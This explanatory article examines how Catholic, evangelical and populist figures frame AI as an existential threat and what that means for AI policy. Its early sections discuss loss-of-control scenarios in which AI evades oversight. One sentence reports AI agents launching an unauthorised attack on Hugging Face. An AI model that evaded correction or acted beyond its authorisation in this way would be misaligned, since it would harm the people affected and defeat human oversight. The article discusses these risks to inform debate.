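# AI as an existential threat in religious and populist politics, and what faith-based concern does to support for AI policy

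## What it means to call AI an existential threat

Since 2025, religious leaders and populist politicians have joined computer scientists in warning that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, in May 2026, and evangelical pastors have preached on the danger. That September, Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and ally of President Donald Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*. Although these warnings sound alike, they may not be about the same danger. This matters for law because a measure that addresses one fear may do nothing about another.

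Most of the available evidence concerns Christians in the United States, but the threat has also been discussed in Britain. In *AI takeover*, published in the church newspaper Evangelicals Now in September 2026, Milla Ling-Davies asked readers whether AI could end humanity.

Several of the people who give these warnings have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so. Those named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include Bannon and his fellow broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore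 and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

The signatories gave different reasons for signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the technology has, by its developers' own account, a significant chance of causing human extinction. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Prince Harry wanted AI to serve humanity, not replace it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising, and said this is what big technology companies mean by "superintelligence". The organisers meant something else by the word. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes their list of concerns, which runs from economic obsolescence through lost freedom, dignity and control to possible extinction.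 A person could sign because of any one of these concerns and give little weight to the others.

### Two senses of "existential"

In the first sense, an existential threat endangers human survival, or human control over the future. The usual starting point is a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition is quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the idea. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that the definition is needlessly strict, because it excludes a catastrophe that spreads suffering across the planet but leaves humanity able to recover. It would also exclude mass unemployment, however much misery that caused.

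The second half of Bostrom's definition includes futures in which nobody dies. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An AI system's ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans could lead to this, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific assessment. Some philosophers consider such an outcome a way for humanity not to survive. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, cites Cappelen and colleagues, who in 2025 included loss of autonomy in this category, along with extinction and near-extinction.

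Discussions of AI as an existential threat usually concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The worry is that people could hardly stop such a system if its goals conflicted with theirs. Definitions vary slightly. Bostrom requires that it greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, while the Future of Life Institute describes it as outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sauchelli points out that a less capable system might still pose an existential risk.

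In the second sense, AI threatens what it means to be human, leaving the species alive but diminished. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, an essay by a researcher at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls this danger "philosophical" as opposed to "apocalyptic". The essay argues that making judgments is part of being human, and that people get worse at it as they let algorithms decide more for them, such as whom to hire, who gets a loan and what to watch. It adds that recommendation systems remove chance discoveries from life, and that software that writes for students deprives teachers of a way to teach thinking.

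The essayist used the danger to human judgment to play down the danger of machines escaping human control, arguing that AI was nowhere near able to plan and carry out a harmful course of action. That claim has not held up well. Evangelicals Now reported that a swarm of AI agents launched an unauthorised attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. But the concern about judgment does not depend on that claim. People could lose the habit of deciding things for themselves whether or not machines later escape their control, so someone can fear both.

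The two senses of "existential threat" differ in what is lost, not in how quickly it is lost. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, which arrive as an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risks, in which smaller connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. If crossing those thresholds leads to extinction or irreversible collapse, the result is still an existential catastrophe in the first sense.

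Jews and Christians can draw on the old teaching of the image of God (*imago Dei*), which holds that God made humans in his image and that they therefore have a dignity no machine shares. Pope Leo told a Vatican meeting on AI that "machines are tools, not persons", according to The News International's *Pope Leo warns AI's future hinges on human choices*. In the same speech, he mentioned proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood.

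Secular writers on existential risk are loose about who counts as "humanity," and Sauchelli collects examples. The philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher, is not concerned by the mere possibility that our descendants might evolve into a different species. Whether a machine could count as one of us depends largely on what one thinks a person is. It could not easily do so if we are essentially human organisms, a view called animalism, but perhaps some machine could if we are essentially minds. On Ord's wording, a world of morally admirable machines and no *Homo sapiens* might not be an existential catastrophe, but someone who believes that only human beings bear God's image would presumably call it the worst one imaginable.

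Speakers often run the two senses together. On 28 September 2026, on the papal flight home from France, a journalist asked Pope Leo whether he worried that AI could wipe humanity out. *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) quotes him as wanting to ensure that AI never reaches a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report of the same press conference, ends the quotation after "destroy humanity". The omission changes the meaning, because people can be absent from a conversation and still be alive. The pope may have had in mind machines that make decisions in place of humans, or a society in which people no longer matter much. Neither report includes an explanation from him of which he meant.

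### Frames, replacement and populism

To frame an issue is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. The concept's standard form comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's article Entman (1993), in *Framing*, and Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces his definition. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still frame it differently.

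All the camps use the replacement frame, the claim that AI will take the place of human beings as workers, companions, decision-makers or a species. Aaj Tak's *AI और बेकाबू ऑटोमेशन से नौकरियों को खतरा* reported in Hindi on a post on X about jobs, in which Pope Leo wrote that no algorithm can take the place of human understanding or of a worker's worth. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute accuses companies of racing towards AI "designed to replace people". The pope was writing about livelihoods, and Aguirre about machines smarter than any human. Because "replace" covers both concerns, it is a useful word for a coalition, but readers can't easily tell from it what any member fears.

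Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people. Populists can cast the executives who build AI as that elite. Dastin (2025) took Bannon's signature as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right at a time when many people with ties to Silicon Valley hold influential posts in the Trump administration. But populists can just as easily blame people who warn about AI, so populist language doesn't determine which side of the AI question a populist will take. Trump has called AI risk a "hoax" spread by revolutionaries, and The American Conservative describes his allies blaming effective altruism, a movement that applies a form of utilitarian reasoning to doing good.

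### Five questions to ask of any warning

Because the vocabulary is so elastic, it helps to put the same five questions to every speech, sermon or petition:

1. What is in danger: survival, control, human dignity, livelihood or self-government?
2. What or who endangers it?
3. How likely is the harm, and how soon?
4. What remedy does the speaker ask for?
5. Who should act?

The second question divides even people who share a faith. In a sermon described in Mint's *AI has a god problem*, Pastor Joseph Hutchinson attributed the ambition to the machine, telling his Baptist congregation in South Carolina that "AI wants to be God". A commentator in Blaze Media's *The real AI danger is not godless machines but godless men* rejects that view, arguing that AI is an object and can only be godless, and that the danger comes from the godless people who build and direct it.

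Some researchers give numerical estimates of the risk. Mares reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, spoke of everyone dying by the end of the decade. The pope gave no figure or date, but told journalists that he sleeps at night and that they should take the experts' concerns seriously.

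Alarm about AI also does not predict which policy someone will support. Hutchinson links AI to the Book of Revelation, yet he agrees with Trump that America should not slow development and let China get ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose business depends on AI, has called for companies and governments to bring about a slowdown. On the plane, Leo asked for dialogue, study and investigation among political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations, a much milder request than the prohibition his adviser Benanti endorsed.

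Two invented sentences show how far apart similar warnings can lie:

- *Invented sentence A:* "Superintelligent machines may end humanity within ten years unless governments ban them."
- *Invented sentence B:* "Greedy machine-makers are ending our humanity today, and only families who unplug can stop them."

The two statements express different concerns, though a quick listener would take both to be about AI ending humanity. Speaker A fears for human survival, blames the machines, thinks the harm is possible within a decade, and wants governments to ban superintelligence. Speaker B fears for human dignity, blames the manufacturers, thinks the harm is certain and already under way, and wants households to give up the products. Neither remedy would address the other speaker's concern, because a ban on superintelligence would leave families with the chatbots they have now, and giving up chatbots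 at home would not delay superintelligence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Official texts, sermons and speeches, when read in full, are good evidence of what leaders say but weak evidence of what followers think. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cites Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right, but one prominent evangelical's signature is mainly evidence of his own views. Joint declarations are also hard to interpret because they don't show which clause led each signatory to sign. For example, Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the leaders who met in Rome in October 2025 asked for AI that preserves human dignity, prevents harm and stays under human control.

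Polls can measure what believers themselves think, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In the American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured unregulated development. On this basis, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because a person who declines to endorse unregulated development may want light rules and a fast race, or may have no view. Most respondents also accepted extinction and loss of control as a "very good reason" not to build such systems, but they might not have raised these concerns unprompted. National totals also cannot show whether religious people answer differently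 from other people.

Polls of this kind also tend to measure which side people take but not salience, which is how much an issue affects their political choices. A large majority of voters may support strict AI rules without ever basing a vote on the issue.

To learn whether a message changes minds, researchers need an experiment. They randomly assign people to read different texts, such as one about extinction and one about the image of God, and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. But reading a paragraph in a survey is a poor substitute for hearing a sermon from one's own pastor, and any change in opinion may fade before election day.

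Case records, such as testimony, letters to legislators, lobbying disclosures and votes, show who acted and in what order, and they should also show who paid. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) announced the two organisations' project to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for helping their communities with AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute, a secular campaign group, supported the project. If a pastor who used those tools later petitions a senator, the petition is a religious act and may be sincere, but the institute will have had some part in it.

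None of these kinds of evidence can establish on its own that faith shapes policy. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports the view of two Catholic AI specialists that the Church is already helping to shape the discussion, and the pope says that many people in different fields have contacted the Vatican since his encyclical appeared. Both claims may well be true, but they concern discussion rather than legislation. A legislator who votes for an AI bill after a visit from clergy may have already planned to vote for it. To find out, researchers would need a record of what the legislator said before the visit, and some sign that the clergy's message sways voters the legislator needs.

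## What the Catholic Church's documents say about AI

The Vatican has set out its view of AI in two long documents, a note issued under Pope Francis in January 2025 and an encyclical issued by Leo XIV in May 2026. The note mentions human extinction in a passage about weapons, but gives far more space to what people may do to one another with AI and what they may come to believe about themselves.

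### Two kinds of intelligence

Two departments of the Vatican's central administration, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, wrote the note, titled *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"). Filipović, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes it in a commentary also titled *Antiqua et nova* as a summary of statements that popes and Vatican offices had made over several years. Francis approved the note, according to 9colonne's *The Vatican speaks out*. The dicasteries wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped that others would read it too.

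*Antiqua et Nova* begins by praising technology. It connects intelligence with the image of God (paragraph 1) and calls science and engineering part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation (paragraph 2). It argues that AI differs from most inventions because its makers want it to imitate the intelligence that designed it (paragraph 3). AI can also make certain choices autonomously and reach solutions its programmers did not foresee. Secular researchers who worry about loss of control start from the same fact. The note draws a broader conclusion, that AI raises questions about ethical responsibility and human safety.

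Much of the document concerns the word "intelligence". Computer scientists have often defined it by performance. For example, a machine passes the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if a person cannot tell its written answers from a human's. The dicasteries instead use an older account, taken largely from Thomas Aquinas, in which intelligence includes both step-by-step reasoning and a direct grasp of truth (paragraph 14). It belongs to a creature with a body, who lives among other people and seeks what is true and good. By that standard, AI can perform tasks but cannot think (paragraph 12), and the dicasteries prefer to call it a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (paragraph 35). Andrea Tornielli, writing in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano that February, complained that the name "artificial intelligence" misleads people.

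The dicasteries have a practical reason to care how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is only the ability to complete tasks, and people's worth depends on their intelligence, then a person who can do little is worth little. In paragraph 34 they say that human dignity comes from being made in God's image, not from skill or success, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have it in full. People would therefore keep that dignity even if a machine outperformed them at everything.

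The argument is a much weaker answer to the fear that AI could end humanity. A Catholic can accept the dicasteries' whole account of intelligence and still believe that superintelligence might kill everyone. Whether a system thinks, in Aquinas's sense, has little bearing on whether its operators can shut it down, and a program that performs tasks without grasping truth could still perform a disastrous one.

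### Extinction and control

In paragraph 9, the dicasteries report that some researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence, a single system that can work in every field a human mind can, and that some expect it to lead to superintelligence. Other people fear that such possibilities could one day eclipse the human person, and others welcome the prospect. The dicasteries describe all this as hypothetical and do not say who is right.

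*Antiqua et nova* discusses extinction in its section on warfare. Paragraph 100 repeats Francis's call for a prohibition on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike a target without direct human intervention, because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. Paragraph 101 argues that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It says that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk", because the technology could "threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and that this danger demands serious attention.

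So a Vatican document had used the language of existential risk, and taken the risk seriously, more than a year before Leo's encyclical. But the catastrophe in paragraph 101 comes from weapons. The secular argument about loss of control doesn't have to start with weapons, because a system that escapes correction could begin as a research assistant or a trading program. A treaty on autonomous weapons would address the concern in paragraph 101 but wouldn't cover such a system.

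In paragraph 102, the dicasteries then write that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but that the more immediate and pressing concern is misuse by people with malicious intentions. They cite humanity's record of atrocities as a reason for worry. Many secular experts share these priorities, but events can make such a judgment outdated, and the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face came only eighteen months later.

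Francis had also spoken about control, though usually in a different sense from the one engineers use. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he wrote that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves. At the G7 summit in Italy that June, he told heads of government that humanity would have no hope if people lost the ability to make decisions about their own lives and depended on the choices of machines. He asked them to secure a space for proper human control over the choices AI programs make.

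Engineers who fear loss of control imagine operators who try to stop a system and fail, whereas Francis was describing people who could stop it but have given up deciding for themselves. A judge who follows a program's advice in every sentencing decision has given up deciding in this way, even if the program can be switched off. The two fears overlap because a society that has handed its decisions to machines may notice too late that it cannot take them back.

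In the peace message, Francis proposed a binding international treaty to regulate the development and use of AI in its many forms. This would go much further than voluntary ethics codes. Such a treaty could prohibit superintelligence, but he didn't ask for a ban.

### Power, work and false gods

Catholic writers trace the human danger of AI to what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. He meant a habit of treating everything, including people, as material to be mastered and used efficiently. In paragraph 107, he argued that the products of technology are not neutral, because they shape how people live and which choices they have, often to suit powerful groups. On this view, whether a tool is good or bad depends on more than its user. For example, a company that buys software to rank job applicants by predicted output has accepted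 a view of what makes a good worker before any manager uses it.

The dicasteries apply this to AI. In paragraph 53 they warn that a few powerful companies control its main applications. In paragraph 54 they link AI to the technocratic paradigm's assumption that technology alone can solve the world's problems, and they fear that efficiency will push aside human dignity and fraternity. These concerns come close to the populists' complaint about an elite, but the dicasteries are not populists, because they don't describe the public as virtuous and they expect ordinary users to misuse AI as well.

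Paragraph 67 of *Antiqua et nova* makes a more specific criticism than the familiar warning about unemployment. It says that AI is supposed to take over dull tasks, yet often forces workers to keep up with the speed and demands of machines. It adds that AI can strip workers of their skills, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive jobs. A warehouse worker whose scanner times every movement may have cause for this complaint even if he keeps his job, and a warning only about unemployment would overlook him.

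Transhumanism, the effort to take human beings beyond their biological limits through technology, conflicts more directly with Catholic teaching. In the 2023 exhortation *Laudate Deum*, Francis wrote that the latest technology starts from the idea of a human being without limits, an idea he blamed on the technocratic paradigm. In *Humans and AI*, the Jesuit theologian Kowalczyk (2025) discusses the 2025 note and contrasts the "enhancement" of human beings with the Christian vision of people created in God's image.

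The dicasteries also warn against worshipping AI. They argue in paragraph 105 that AI may tempt people more than the idols in the Bible did, because those idols had mouths but could not speak, while AI at least gives the illusion of speaking. In their view, a person who puts AI in God's place is really worshipping humanity and becomes a slave to something people made. Unlike Pastor Hutchinson, who describes an AI that "wants to be God", the dicasteries attribute that ambition to people.

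### The new encyclical and the old social question

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV had told the cardinals that he chose his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the first great industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

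*Rerum novarum* was about factory workers. Leo XIII wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the labouring poor a yoke little better than slavery. He rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also held that a wage must be enough to live on, even if the worker had agreed to less. He supported workers' associations and said that the state should give special protection to the poor. Later popes returned to "the social question", as it was called at the time, on the encyclical's anniversaries. In *Laborem exercens* (1981), for the ninetieth, John Paul II wrote that technology is normally the worker's ally but can become almost an adversary when it takes away jobs or the satisfaction of doing them.

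Treating AI as a social question therefore means asking who owns it, who works under it and what legal protection is owed to people who lose by it. An engineer who wants to know whether AI is safe will test the system, but a reader of *Rerum novarum* will also ask about wages and bargaining power, and could find even a perfectly obedient AI unjust. The approach also has a weakness. The industrial revolution was cruel, but societies had decades to pass factory acts and build unions, and nobody feared that the machines would escape human control. If AI could cause an irreversible disaster within a few years, the history of labour law is a poor guide to how much time there is to respond.

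Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) gives the encyclical's length as 42,000 words in five chapters. Leo discusses the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story in which people try to build a tower that reaches heaven and God scatters them. He also discusses work, war, concentrated power and transhumanism. Like Francis, he denies that technology is morally neutral.

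The encyclical centres on human dignity, the common good, solidarity and shared responsibility, according to *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an announcement from the Diocese of Hamilton in Canada. In Catholic teaching, the common good means the social conditions that allow people and groups to flourish, and solidarity is a firm commitment to one another's good. At the launch, Leo called AI an "epochal turning point" and warned against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination. Exclusion and domination are mostly things that some people do to others, so his warning fits the social question better than the fear of a machine that nobody controls.

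He addressed it to Catholics and non-Catholics alike. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes him inviting "all members of the Church and of the human family" to face the challenges with courage and to cooperate in building a more fraternal society. The invitation asks everyone for moral effort, and legislators would have to work out for themselves which bill it supports.

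### How far an encyclical binds Catholics

An encyclical is a formal papal letter on teaching. It has more authority than a note from two Vatican departments, even one the pope has approved, but its form alone does not make it infallible. The Second Vatican Council taught in *Lumen gentium* (1964) that Catholics owe a "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's ordinary teaching. The degree of submission depends on the kind of document, how often the pope repeats the point and how he words it.

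Catholic theology also separates moral principles from judgments about changing circumstances. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith acknowledged in *Donum veritatis* (1990) that Church authorities' judgments on questions that mix the two have sometimes contained deficiencies. So Catholics may not hold that a worker has no more dignity than a machine, but they have much more freedom to disagree with a pope about how quickly AI will improve or whether a particular law would help. They have the same freedom on the probability of human extinction. A pope who called it high would be passing on his advisers' estimate, and a Catholic who found that estimate too high or too low would not be dissenting from the faith.

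### The Vatican and the AI companies

The Vatican has for years held talks with the people who build AI. Its best-known regular meeting is the Minerva Dialogues, which bring scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers together with theologians and Church officials. Francis told the participants in March 2023 that AI could benefit humanity if its developers acted ethically. He also warned them about courts that use algorithms to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Such predictions rely on data about the offender's past, he said, and societies must not let algorithms exclude mercy, forgiveness or the hope that a person can change.

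In February 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had promoted. Cisco signed in 2024. The signatories endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Nobody can enforce the Rome Call, and its principles are broad enough that a large company could sign without changing a product. The signatures show that the firms wanted to be associated with the Church, but are little evidence of what they did afterwards.

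Leo presented the encyclical himself, though most popes have left such presentations to cardinals, and the audience of AI experts included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Wikipedia's article *Magnifica Humanitas*. Olah is known for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. His attendance is evidence that Anthropic had access to the Vatican, but not that he or the company influenced the text, which Leo had signed ten days earlier. Still, the arrangement deserves some wariness, because Leo was warning about concentrated power and Olah co-founded one of the companies that hold it.

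### How others received the message

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has been less polite. In November 2025 Leo wrote on X that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity, and he called on all builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment as part of their work. Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he deleted after an outcry. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 had already listed "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. He treated the pope's moral appeal and the extinction warnings as part of the same obstruction, although the people who make them often want different things.

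The encyclical drew opposite responses from people who dislike talk of AI doom. Some praised Leo for avoiding it, while an opinion piece at Fox News called the encyclical hostile to progress. That charge fits poorly with the tradition Leo inherited, which treats invention as a share in God's work, though Catholic social teaching does accept slower progress for the sake of workers and the poor. Leo's remarks about extinction on the flight from France in September gave those who had praised him less reason to do so.

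## What evangelical, Latter-day Saint and other religious bodies have said

No Protestant leader has authority over all the others, so none can do what Leo XIV did. American evangelicals publish open letters, resolutions and statements of principle, which commit only the people who signed or voted for them. Since 2019, Southern Baptist officials have written mainly about human dignity and, lately, about AI in church. Another group of evangelical leaders, some with ties to Trump, began voicing fears of uncontrollable machines in 2025, and within five months several of them were opposing superintelligence.

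### Southern Baptists, 2019 to 2026

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The statement's twelve articles cover topics including privacy, sexuality and public policy, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*. More than 70 faith leaders signed it, according to Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings*.

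The signatories were most concerned about human dignity. They wrote that only people bear God's image, that nobody can pass moral responsibility to a machine, and that AI should never receive the authority to govern, which God gave to human beings. They said the public has a part in shaping AI policy but proposed no specific law. They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities one day, but told Christians that they "must not fear the future", because God rules history and nothing will replace people as the bearers of his image.

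The 2019 signatories gave an assurance about how history ends rather than an estimate of how likely a disaster is. That assurance does not rule out a catastrophe caused by AI, since Christians have always known that terrible things can happen before the end. A person who trusts God can still want a law against dangerous machines. But the assurance may make extinction harder to take seriously, because many Christians expect Christ to return to a world with people in it.

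Some readers complained that the statement was theologically narrow. The ERLC later replied that this was deliberate, because the signatories were "not claiming to speak for all evangelicals".

Delegates to the Convention's annual meeting in 2023 then adopted a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. Baptist Press, the Convention's news service, calls it the first statement on AI by a denomination. The delegates asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate the technology with great care. They asked Christians to approach AI with hope, avoiding both fearful rejection and uncritical enthusiasm, and to help shape it before it changed their churches. As in 2019, they put human dignity at the centre and left the details of regulation to others. Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, so even this resolution did not bind any church.

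The third text, Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), is about ministry. Pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist entity worked on it at an April 2026 meeting in Brentwood, Tennessee, at the headquarters of Lifeway, the Convention's publisher. Jason Thacker was the principal drafter. When the first statement appeared, Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) introduced him as the ERLC's creative director.

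The drafters tell ministers to be open with their congregations about using AI, to do their own work on sermons, and to be very careful about entering people's personal details into AI systems. They say that AI should never replace counselling or mentoring, and that making disciples "cannot be automated or outsourced in the name of efficiency and convenience". This is the replacement frame applied to the clergy, in which the pastor's job is in danger and should be protected because congregants need another person.

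The Brentwood Statement contains nothing about extinction, superintelligence, loss of control or regulation. Its drafters were advising ministers on ministry, so the omission is only weak evidence of their views on those subjects. In one sentence that bears on the larger danger, they write that God controls everything, including the development of AI, and so "nothing will be created that surprises Him". This repeats the assurance of 2019 after seven years of rapid progress in AI, but the subject has narrowed from war, work and government to the conduct of the church. That November, Alabama Baptists' State Board of Missions similarly reminded believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God or the Bible, according to *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026).

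### The letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025, the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Moore had served on Trump's evangelical executive board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez spoke at his first inauguration, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill* counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the first signatories, and the list later grew to 32. It includes Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, but none of the Southern Baptist officials named in the Brentwood Statement.

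Moore and Rodriguez write that America "must win" the AI race and that "there is no alternative", but they oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

The signatories hold both positions by distinguishing AI tools from machines that act on their own and outthink their makers. They want America to quickly develop "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases and solve practical problems". A program that reads scans or proposes new drugs would be such a tool, because a doctor or chemist decides what to do with its output. By this distinction, a country could win by having the best tools and would lose nothing by refusing to build the second kind. The signatories can therefore say that they do not want the AI revolution to slow down, only to accelerate responsibly.

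The letter doesn't define winning. Perrigo notes that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence first, and his AI adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would endanger America's position. If winning means reaching general intelligence first, the winner will have built something very close to what the letter opposes. Trump, if he read the letter quickly, could take "We must win" as approval of what he was already doing.

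The signatories also don't explain what America should do if China builds the machines that America declines to build. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has argued that an AI nobody can control gives its owner no lasting advantage, so the first country to build one would lose along with everyone else. His argument would remove the contradiction, but it isn't in the letter.

Read strictly, the signatories' objection to machines "that nobody knows how to control" would lapse once engineers learned to control them. But the signatories also see "profound theological and ethical questions" in creating an intelligence that might surpass people, and they say that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. They give no example to support this sweeping claim. Still, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could bring about such a world, so at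 least one of their worries would remain even if the control problem were solved.

The signatories rely on others to judge how likely disaster is, and they give no probability or date of their own. They mention hundreds of researchers and industry leaders who have warned of massive human suffering, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and a remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI might plausibly end the world.

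Their requests are modest by comparison. They suggest that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, so that people of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive can consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also hope the government will keep AI away from "nefarious actors". They do not request a ban, licence or compulsory test, and an advisory council would have no power to stop a company from building the machine that the letter describes.

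The signatories may have praised Trump and talked of victory partly to get a hearing, or they may have meant every word. They tell him that he leads the world by "Divine Providence" and that God has positioned him "for such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther, in which Mordecai urges the queen to plead with the king for her people's lives. In October 2025 Moore went further and endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence. That is consistent with the letter if "victory" always meant victory with AI tools rather than with superintelligence.

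### The Rome joint statement

That same week, Moore also signed a joint statement at a summit on AI ethics in Rome. The American Security Foundation organised the summit, which brought together about forty religious leaders, academics and technologists. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, the same day as the Statement on Superintelligence, though Christian Daily gives the 23rd. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed both statements. Ryan T. Anderson, who leads the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington, also signed the Rome statement, as EPPC (2025) announced.

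The Rome signatories set out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. They also want independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, they would require AI to cite its sources and state its limitations. They also ask for safeguards to keep it from replacing human relationships or spiritual authorities. The association calls the 2025 document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but that is the name of the Vatican's 2020 text, which the signatories cite as an earlier work.

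The five principles would not stop a company from building superintelligence, provided that the system was accurate, secure and respectful. The signatories address superintelligence separately. Christian Daily quotes them calling for a "collective moral red line", under which people "must not develop superintelligence until we agree it is safe, controllable" and wanted by the broader public. The drafters probably borrowed from the secular Statement on Superintelligence, since the wording is so close. But they call for a moral line rather than a prohibition, and they leave out the requirement for scientific consensus. They also don't specify who "we" are or who would enforce the line.

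The signatories' reason for drawing this line is partly religious. "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity," they write, shortly after urging people to refuse to worship AI "no matter its achievements". In this view, loss of control resembles idolatry because in both cases people end up serving something they made. A secular engineer would care about being able to shut AI down but not about whether people worship it, while the signatories have grounds to care about both. Their statement comes closer than any other institutional statement by American evangelicals and their allies to connecting the argument about control with the argument about dignity.

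They describe present dangers at greatest length, saying that AI systems give biased answers and substitute their own authority for human judgment. Kristine Torjesen, who signed for BioLogos, a group that works to reconcile science and Christian faith, added that governments can use facial recognition to find and arrest members of religious minorities. She wants an international ban on AI that wages war autonomously. Tyler Deaton, the founder of the American Security Foundation, told Deseret News that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". He was worried about models hostile to religion, a danger that would remain even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

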